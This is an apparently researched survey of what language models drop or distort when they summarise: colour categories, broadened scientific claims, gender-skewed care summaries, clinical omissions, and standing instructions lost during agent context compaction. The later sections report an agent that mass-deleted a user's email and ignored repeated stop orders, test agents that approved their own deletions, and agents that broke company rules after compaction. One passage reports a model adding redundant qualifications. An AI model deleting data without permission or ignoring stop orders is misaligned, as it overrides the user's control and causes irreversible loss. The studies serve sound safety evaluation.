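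The closest human evidence to their everyday nouns concerns household containers. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) used names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 pictures of containers. They based the distortion measure on how similar the containers seemed to people, using an experiment in which 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles. The monolingual speakers' names fell short of the optimum by 0.16 in Dutch and 0.18 in French. They then shuffled the containers 10,000 times for each language while keeping the statistical pattern of the names. Every shuffled version was less efficient, with average shortfalls of 0.29 in Dutch and 0.31 in French.

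The sorters may have grouped the containers partly by their Dutch names, which would make the names look more efficient than they are. Dutch and French are also closely related. Zaslavsky and colleagues say their account of how people perceive containers needs further validation. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) says that applying this framework to domains without a continuous perceptual space often depends on ad hoc choices. The evidence for near-optimality is therefore stronger for colour than for nouns in general.

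### Language models naming colours

Shani and colleagues scored human categories, apparently in a model's space. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, instead scored models' colour names with the measure based on human perception. They gave 39 models the 330 chips, mostly as red, green and blue values, and asked them to choose from fourteen English colour words.

By this measure, the models were often worse than people. Many made fewer distinctions than English speakers do, and some produced no coherent categories. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to the English categories, but Llama 3.3 70B did not, despite its size. In Olmo 2 32B, agreement with English rose mainly during instruction training, so learning to predict text doesn't fully explain it.

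When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models colours as CIELAB coordinates instead of red, green and blue (RGB) values, the models' categories became much noisier. CIELAB is closer to how people perceive colour, but the models may have seen far more colours written in RGB.

A model could do well on this test by repeating English usage from its training data. To look for the model's own preferences, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment in which people learn made-up colour words from one another. A model saw some colours paired with random labels, described only as "features", and then labelled all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. In theory, if all the learners reason in the same Bayesian way, the answers eventually reflect the learners' prior preferences rather than the initial labels.

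All four models moved towards efficient systems, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini's chains became more efficient than those of human participants and covered the same range of complexity as human languages. Gemma, Qwen and Llama settled on simpler systems with fewer distinctions. They may have had difficulty learning from many examples at once, since the version with fourteen labels required 84 examples. The models might also have recognised the numbers as colours. In a small test with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini again developed compact categories, but Imel and Zaslavsky did not measure their efficiency.

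Having to choose a word may itself produce efficient categories. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed naming systems about as efficient as human ones, and this efficiency depended on communicating in discrete symbols. A language model's internal vectors are not restricted to discrete symbols, so they may be a poor guide to what the model discards when it puts something into words.

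In newer tests with images, models' agreement with people is also uneven. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models name typical colours much as people do but diverge on others. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models that match images with text, using 100 colour-related words, and found that many were still further from the human consensus than people are. In the 2025 tests, models also named the same colour differently on different objects, so a distortion measure fitted to plain colour chips might not predict how the same models describe a photograph.

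## Missing qualifications and needs in science and care summaries

A summary that leaves out the dose used in a drug trial, or a chest infection noted in a care record, may change a prescription or a care plan, whereas mistaking one shade of red for another rarely changes what anyone does. Such omissions are easy to overlook because everything in the summary can still be true.

### From one trial to a general claim

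A trial's result applies to the people, doses and time period studied. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether language models keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion *generalised* if it described a whole category without giving a quantity (a "generic", such as "parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. All other conclusions were *restricted*. A model overgeneralised when it put a generalised conclusion into its summary of a text that had none. They compared summaries with the original wording, so they did not judge whether the evidence would have supported the broader claim.

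One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary calls dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. It changes the past tense to the present and omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week duration. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn that the trial left open the effects of longer treatment. The summary also calls the drug safe, although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

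The newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a generalised conclusion. That left 80 that a model could broaden. Some models received three different requests: a plain one, one that told them to work step by step, and one that told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. The numbers of abstracts they broadened were:

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
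|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

When the older models changed a claim, they mostly made it generic or put it in the present tense. Given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 25.5% of its summaries and the present tense in 20.5%. It added a recommendation in only 2.5% and removed one in 3.5%, so it broadened findings without giving more advice overall.

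Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds that a summary contained such conclusions were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the experts. Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison, and the researchers note that press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate.

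### What the errors imply

These counts cover errors in both directions, so the inverse formula applies to them. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 of the 20 generalised ones. It therefore wrote 65 generalised summaries and 35 restricted ones. The implied distortion is

log₂[(32/35) / (48/65)] ≈ 0.31 for broadening a restricted conclusion

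log₂[(17/65) / (3/35)] ≈ 1.61 for narrowing a generalised one

or about 5 to 1. Much of this ratio comes from the choice of abstracts. If half of them had contained generalised conclusions and ChatGPT-4o had made both errors at the same rates, the ratio would have been only about 1.4 to 1. With just three narrowed abstracts, the estimate is also rough.

A word limit may explain the missing doses and durations, but it can't explain the change of tense, because "was" and "is" are each one word. The model may treat the two versions as equivalent. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading models may interpret generic statements more broadly than the writers of those statements intend, and suggests this as a cause of overbroad summaries.

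The request to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they did not test the idea. The request also doesn't specify which differences count as inaccuracies, which could explain why it didn't help but not why it made the summaries worse.

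Instructions work better when they name the property to preserve. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied changes in how certain a text sounds, such as when "may cause" becomes "causes". Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version expressed more certainty. Its judgements matched the human raters' consensus better than the average rater's did.

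On the scientific sentences, telling models to keep the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the number of changes, but increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases. A further instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases nearly equal in number, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from the originals.

### Results that point the other way

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones and that Claude models overgeneralised least. Studies of related errors in 2026 models do not show the same pattern.

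*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search the web and write cited reports. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. On a set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are approximate, because a human reader agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's findings of material overstatement.

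The agents overstate findings partly because they don't read most of the pages they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. Both relied mostly on search snippets, which may have left out the qualifications. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the overstated share fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Either change alone helped much less.

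Belem and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered the certainty of 31% and raised it for 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 still raised certainty more often (32%) than it lowered it (24%). Llama 3.3, which had overgeneralised most in the earlier study, raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific sentences, and lowered it more often on radiology reports. But when the five main models, including Llama 3.3, summarised or rewrote whole abstracts, all of them raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not fully validated this measurement for longer texts.

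The two studies' findings also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of generalised conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting. In the sentence-rewriting experiments, temperature 0 produced more changes in certainty, mostly increases.

GPT-6 Astra can be overcautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 8%. Two PhD students checked a selection of its changes against the full papers and judged that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications were redundant. When asked only to polish the text, GPT-6 Astra added almost no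 qualifications.

GPT-6 Astra was revising text in this experiment, not summarising it, so the results can't show which qualifications it would drop to save space. They do show that the same model can narrow claims or leave them unchanged, depending on the request.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

Social workers in England write long notes about the people they assess, and some local authorities now use language models to summarise the notes. If a summary omits a person's chest infection, a reader can't tell whether the model gave it little weight or ran out of room. To address this, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had models summarise each record twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

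The records described the needs of 617 older people in London. Rickman excluded texts that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected spelling and punctuation in the rest and then produced a gender-swapped version of each. A program checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, giving 29,616 summaries.

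The optimal-compressor equation shows what this design isolates. Let x be a record and count only whether its summary keeps a particular need, ignoring pronouns. Then

log [p(keep | x) / p(omit | x)] = log [p(keep) / p(omit)] + β [d(x, omit) − d(x, keep)]

The first term on the right depends on how often summaries mention the need overall, so it is the same for both versions. Subtracting the woman's equation from the man's cancels this term and leaves β times the difference in the penalty for omission. Suppose a model mentions a need in 60% of summaries about men and 50% of summaries about women. The difference in log odds is log₂(0.6/0.4) − log₂(0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.58 bits. The length of the record, the number of words needed to describe the condition and its medical importance are the same for both versions, so none of them can cause the gap.

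A single summary cannot reveal this difference because it covers only one gender. Comparing summaries for both genders reveals it, but doesn't show how much comes from the harm assigned to missing a woman's illness and how much from a prediction that readers will ask about it less often.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of Rickman's measures. Google's Gemma showed the largest:

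| Terms in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall gaps are modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but individual summaries can differ sharply. Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the woman's version, she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "subsequent health complications".

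The two older models in the test, BART and T5, differed in smaller ways. BART used more subjective language about men, and in one pair of summaries it added that the woman made unwise decisions about her care, but not that the man did.

Part of Gemma's gap may come from style. The model used the word "text" 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men, because it more often began women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes". Saying that "the text describes Mrs Smith's healthcare needs" takes up space without naming any of them. Her needs are still missing from the summary, but the cause may be phrasing rather than how the model weighs her illness, and the equation does not separate these causes.

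Rickman checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 diagnoses that were not in the original records, 11 of them about women. The gap therefore comes mainly from omissions in the women's summaries, which a test that counted only invented diagnoses would miss.

Rickman did not test whether social workers would allocate less care after reading the women's versions. He also cites a study of Wikipedia summaries that found more gender bias in Llama 3, so the model's good result in his test may not carry over to other texts. According to dig.watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma was by then in its third generation. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the paired test on 2026 models.

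### Omissions and inventions in clinical summaries

Hospitals use language models to summarise patients' charts and to draft notes from recorded consultations. In several studies, clinicians counted important omissions separately from invented statements (hallucinations).

The relative frequency of omissions and hallucinations varies between studies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. According to *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of automatic omission detection, 47% of those summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians commented on 147 chart summaries from a tool that is spreading across the United States. They flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.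 One hallucination described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of ten models, also reports that current models rarely invent clinical findings. This doesn't prove that models invent less because they omit more. If there were such a trade-off, reducing one error within a single system would increase the other. For example, if a record hints at heart failure without confirming it, a cautious summariser leaves it out and risks an omission, while a bolder one states it and risks an invention. None of these counts comes from varying the caution of a single system, and their tasks and definitions differ. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

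The balance between omissions and hallucinations also depends on how much harm the errors could do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 356 notes that a system drafted from consultations. Omissions affected 64 notes and hallucinations 41. Reviewers rated the omissions as potentially serious in 7 notes and the hallucinations in 9. Omissions were therefore more common overall, but there was little difference between the two when only potentially serious errors were counted.

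Omissions are also harder to define, because a summary has to leave out most of a chart and a reviewer must decide which missing facts matter. *CARE* (2026) is a method for flagging errors in medical summaries. In a test on short consultation notes, the rate of important omissions it failed to flag was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The sample was only about 15 documents, but the two clinicians were evidently applying different distortion measures. On longer hospital records, their labels gave almost the same rate.

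A doctor's summary is an imperfect reference for judging a model's. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that a doctor's summary may contain facts that were never in the material the model received, and may leave out useful facts that were. A comparison would make the model seem to have omitted the former and, if it included the latter, to have invented them. Doctors also make mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated primary care records, raters found similar numbers of inaccuracies in both kinds of summary. They preferred the AI's version in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out fewer important facts.

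### Retelling the same story

A weak preference may not be visible in a single summary but may become visible after several successive ones. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes an experiment with 1,080 people in chains of three. Like Rickman's pairs, each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disgusting version traced the infection to contaminated faeces.

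*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews what tends to survive such chains. People pass on negative information more than positive, social information more than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype more than details that contradict it. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave this kind of material to a language model in 2023, and the review reports that many of the same biases appear when models do the summarising. The models probably learned these biases from human writing in their training data. A detail about a patient that contradicts a stereotype would then be at particular risk of being left out, although these experiments used short stories, not medical records.

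Models preserve expressions of uncertainty less well. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output over five rounds and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty happened in the first round, but for radiology reports it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed flat. This may be because the radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific ones, giving the models more to remove, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

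The kind of hedge may also matter. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges and kept more of the formal expressions of uncertainty. A summary could therefore lose a speaker's hesitation and still sound suitably cautious.

Newer models do not always drift. Liao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 polish the same paragraphs three times in a row. Neither this task nor the paraphrasing chain imposed a length limit, so the models did not have to leave anything out. After the third round, each model had retracted only 0.2% of the original claims. When GPT-6 Astra instead reviewed each version critically before revising it, it retracted 25% of the claims in the first round, and 17% were still retracted after the third.

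## An inbox agent and the instruction to ask first

An AI agent that continues from a summary of its own session usually works without the original messages, whereas a doctor who doubts a summary can check the patient's record. In February 2026, an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She blamed the loss of an instruction when the agent's session was summarized.

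### The OpenClaw incident

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's email, calendar and other accounts. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows the agent running bulk-deletion commands, one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capital letters. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down.

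Ahmed's *Fortune* article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) reports that Meta's safety director had first tried the agent on a small "toy" list of emails and called the move to her whole inbox a "rookie mistake". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

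Yue's posts and screenshot document her instruction, the deletion commands and her orders to stop, which the agent ignored. She inferred the role of compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible because she had given the instruction in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* contrasts chat instructions with the contents of OpenClaw's memory file, which survive compaction. But the published accounts don't include the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, according to a copy of its story in poweredbyai.app's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026).

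Other causes may have contributed. Yue had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but said in a thread on X, cited by Windows Central, that she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop. When she questioned the agent afterwards, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That reply is poor evidence that the instruction had survived, because her question had just restated it.

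### Re-creating the inbox

In *Lost in Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had a mailbox of 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, with the condition from the earlier example, "don't act until I tell you to". Every later message from the user only encouraged the agent to continue. The deletion tool required no separate approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against premature deletion.

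When the history passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. Wang and colleagues saved 20 sessions at this point and continued each one five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Keep going" or "Go on". The agent had not deleted any email in these sessions before compaction. It deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction to ask first was missing from the summary.

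Only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are less precise than the counts suggest, because the five continuations of each summary are not independent. Before compaction, the agent deleted no email in 20 separate sessions, but with so few sessions the true rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

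The agent might also have become more likely to delete email late in a long task, whatever the summary contained. To measure the effect of the missing instruction, Wang and colleagues repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for a little over half of the original 30.

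The 13 remaining failures happened even though the agent had the instruction. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while issuing the deletion command, and eventually deleted eight emails. A compressor can be blamed for poor *retention*, the share of instructions still present in the compressed text. But *compliance*, the share of cases in which the agent follows the instruction, also depends on the model that reads the summary.

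### Five types of standing instruction

One inbox and one instruction can't show how general the problem is, so Wang and colleagues built a larger test suite. They define a side constraint, here called a standing instruction, as something a user says that is not part of the task, is meant to govern the rest of the session, and has no purpose beyond it. In "email Sarah that I'll be late, but show me drafts before sending anything from now on", the email to Sarah is the task, and showing drafts is the standing instruction. They wrote three instructions of each of five types:

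| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but leave the sending to the user |
| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass to a tool | Never write the user's phone number into a file |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer or completes a task | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several equally good options it picks | Use metric units |
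| Output | The form of a reply | Use only bullet points |

Each of the 15 instructions was inserted into 50 histories from each of three sources, with each history about 100,000 tokens long. WildChat contains conversations between the public and older versions of ChatGPT. Hermes Agent contains sessions in which an agent uses tools and writes code. OpenResearcher contains long research sessions that start from a single user request. This gives 750 tests of each compressor per source.

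The instruction could appear in the first, middle, or last user message, or in several chosen at random. Its four framings described it as "an important constraint", as applying for the rest of the session, as both, or as neither. The main tests placed it once, in the first message, and used the framing that described it only as applying for the rest of the session.

GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the instruction from each summary. Using a model as the judge seems a minor weakness here. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human annotator, who hadn't seen its verdicts, on all 50 summaries in a sample, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries. It is also much easier to check whether a summary contains one known sentence than whether a medical summary has left out anything important.

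### How often the instructions survived

Retention averaged 17% across very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns retained almost nothing, because it almost always drops an instruction from the first message. LLMLingua-2, the token-deletion method trained on meeting transcripts, also retained almost nothing, as it had to cut 100,000 tokens to 500. The three open-weight models that wrote summaries averaged about 9% across the prompts and sources tested. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary summariser tested, averaged about 50%, in fewer trials and on histories of 220,000 tokens.

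The summarising prompt mattered too. One prompt, from Anthropic's documentation, asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The other, called Pi, is the one OpenClaw used, and has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. Retention with two of the models was:

| Model and prompt | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
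|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every instruction in the research sessions and very few in the chats, so an average over the three sources would not represent either result.

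Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% in one dataset at 10,000 tokens. The summaries grew much less than the histories. For Hermes Agent, gpt-oss with the Anthropic prompt wrote an average of 672 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 for histories of 100,000. Each summary token therefore had to cover about eight times as many tokens in the longer histories.

Summaries retained instructions more often when they came near the end of the history. When gpt-oss summarised Hermes Agent histories with the Pi prompt, it retained 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Repeating an instruction also helped, but in the WildChat test the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions, which is more than most users would tolerate.

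Emphasizing the instruction modestly increased retention. With neither optional phrase, gpt-oss retained 9% of the instructions in Hermes Agent histories under the Anthropic prompt and 24% under the Pi prompt. Calling the instruction important raised these figures to 22% and 38%. Using both phrases gave 24% and 37%, so the second phrase made almost no further difference.

Process instructions had the lowest average retention with every compressor. Preference instructions tended to do best, but no type averaged above 36%. The order varied between sources, and action instructions sometimes did no better than process instructions. Each type had only three examples, so one unusual instruction could account for much of a difference between types.

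### Effective retention

An instruction can survive in a summary and have no effect, or disappear without consequence because the agent would have behaved that way anyway. To measure the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss a request for each instruction and asked it to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response. They then calculated

effective retention = (C_summary − C_none) / (C_restated − C_none)

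C_summary is the compliance rate when the model has only the summary. C_none is the default rate, with the full history but without the instruction. C_restated is the rate when the instruction follows the summary, immediately before the request. A score of 1 means the summary works as well as restating the instruction, and 0 means it works no better than never giving the instruction.

For Hermes Agent and the Pi prompt, the three rates for gpt-oss were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so effective retention was 14.6/52.3, or about 28%. Without compaction, when the full history still contained the instruction, compliance was 65.1%, which would score only 36% by the same calculation. Most of the gap between an early instruction and a fresh reminder therefore existed before any summarisation.

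A very low score doesn't necessarily mean that any of the instruction survived compression. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the Hermes Agent instructions but still scored 7.5%. The baseline, C_none, comes from the full history, and replacing 100,000 tokens with 500 can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the instruction. A baseline from a summary of the history without the instruction would avoid this problem.

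The multiple-choice format also reminds the model that it has instructions, because each question is about which behaviour is correct under them. In a more realistic test with six of the instructions, the model could write freely and call tools. With summaries by gpt-oss, it complied in 31.8% of cases, compared with 99.7% when the instruction appeared after the summary. Effective retention was 5.5%, compared with 11.2% for the same six instructions in the multiple-choice test, so the easier format had not exaggerated the loss.

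### Low value or failure to notice

These summarisers may have an implicit distortion measure with a small penalty for losing a standing instruction. Lack of space probably does not explain the loss, since the request to use metric units takes about a dozen tokens, roughly 2% of a 600-token summary, and the prompts set no word limit. But the summary would be the same if the summariser had failed to detect the instruction rather than given it little weight.

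The effect of position suggests that whether an instruction survives depends partly on whether the model detects it. An instruction to wait for approval is as important in the first message as in the last, but the summary is far more likely to omit it when it comes first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request to summarise, which comes at the end of the history. They tested this by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens, which brings the first message much closer to that request and barely moves the last. Retention in the Hermes Agent test rose from 36% to 59% for the first message, from 57% to 70% for the middle one, and from 80% to 81% for the last. A fixed preference for some kinds of instruction would not produce this pattern.

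Models also struggle to follow early instructions when the history is uncompressed. When the full Hermes Agent history included an instruction, Qwen3-30B complied 45.7% of the time, compared with 44.5% without it. For Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 39.3% and 37.9%. Both models almost always complied when the instruction came just before the request, so they could understand it. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites Gamage, who found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows and attributed this to attention being spread over more text.

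This evidence may also reflect a compressor's prediction that an old instruction no longer applies. Wang and colleagues built the histories in a way that encourages that prediction. Each WildChat history joins about 128 conversations from different sessions. A program chose them for similar topics, but they were never one continuous piece of work. The researchers added the instruction to a message after the history was assembled, so the assistant's later replies took no account of it. A history might therefore contain an instruction to use only bullet points followed by hundreds of ordinary paragraphs. A human reader could reasonably decide that the instruction no longer applied, even though its wording covered the rest of the session.

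Joining sessions into one history can't explain all the losses. The Hermes Agent histories combine only about seven sessions each. The 100,000-token OpenResearcher histories aren't joined at all, yet the open-weight summarisers retained between 1% and 20% of the instructions in them. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues, and the histories of agents that had read them while working. No compressor retained more than 28.6% of these instructions. Compliance stayed above 80%, even with LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than 1%. Many of the instructions may have asked for something the model would have done anyway, in which case losing them does little harm.

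These results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. All the summarisers except GPT-5.4-mini were open-weight models, and Wang and colleagues found it too expensive to test flagship models with million-token context windows. Retention is higher in real coding sessions, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that summaries there drop rules about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

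Directly asking a summariser to keep instructions helps separate the value it assigns them from its ability to detect them. If it detects an instruction with probability q and includes a detected instruction with probability k, retention is q × k. On WildChat, asking gpt-oss to preserve every standing instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8%. If the request made the model include everything it detected and changed nothing else, q was about 25%, and k without the request was 1.3/24.8, or about 5%. By this estimate, the model missed three quarters of the instructions and, without the request, left out nearly all of those it detected.

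This split is approximate. If the request also helped the model find instructions, q was originally lower and k higher. If the model left out some instructions it had noticed, despite the request, q was higher and k lower. A small model that read one user message at a time and kept a separate register of instructions recorded over 90% of them, which again suggests that a sentence is hard to find in a long history.

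In a deployed agent, the summarising model may never receive the instruction. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, describes a limit of about 40,000 tokens on the conversation text given to the summariser in one request. When a history is longer, the program reserves a quarter of that space for the user's older messages and takes an evenly spread selection if they don't all fit. It also keeps a copy of the active request. An instruction in a message outside the selection could be lost regardless of the model's distortion measure. This describes the software as of late 2026 and may not match the version Yue used.

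The inverse formula would assign a low penalty to losing any instruction the model tends to overlook, even one the model would weight heavily if it noticed it. This is the same problem as with the faulty compressor that cut off the end of every conversation.

Two of the 15 instructions could make a better test. One tells the agent to show its planned action and wait for approval, and the other tells it to go ahead without asking. Losing the first could lead to an irreversible deletion, while losing the second would delay the user only for a moment. An investigator could match the two for length and put them at the same point in the same histories, much as Rickman gave models the same care record for a man and a woman. The model should then be about equally likely to detect either one. If the instruction to wait survived no more often than the other, the summariser's measure would be giving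 little weight to the difference in harm.

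## Company policies and norms learned in training

An agent may follow a rule that its summary omits, because its training taught it the same behaviour. General training probably teaches a model not to publish passwords, but it can't teach the model that a particular company bans purchases above $500. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared these two kinds of rule and tested whether violations depend more on the model that writes the summary or on the model that acts on it.

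### Nine rules and one compaction

Chen wrote nine tasks in which an agent receives a rule, works for a while, and then gets a request that it can satisfy only by breaking the rule. Five of the rules are arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outside addresses, and the other four are general safety norms. A program grades each run by checking whether the agent issued a forbidden tool call, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reply. The tool calls are simulated.

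The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4. None broke a rule while the full rule was visible. After one compaction, they broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% when the rule was still in the summary and 38% when it was missing.

These percentages fit a design with 27 runs per model (nine tasks, three times each), or 189 in all. The models would then have broken a rule in 57 runs, and about 150 of the 189 summaries would have lost the rule. Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for the worst model, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19%. With only 27 runs, GLM-5.1's true rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

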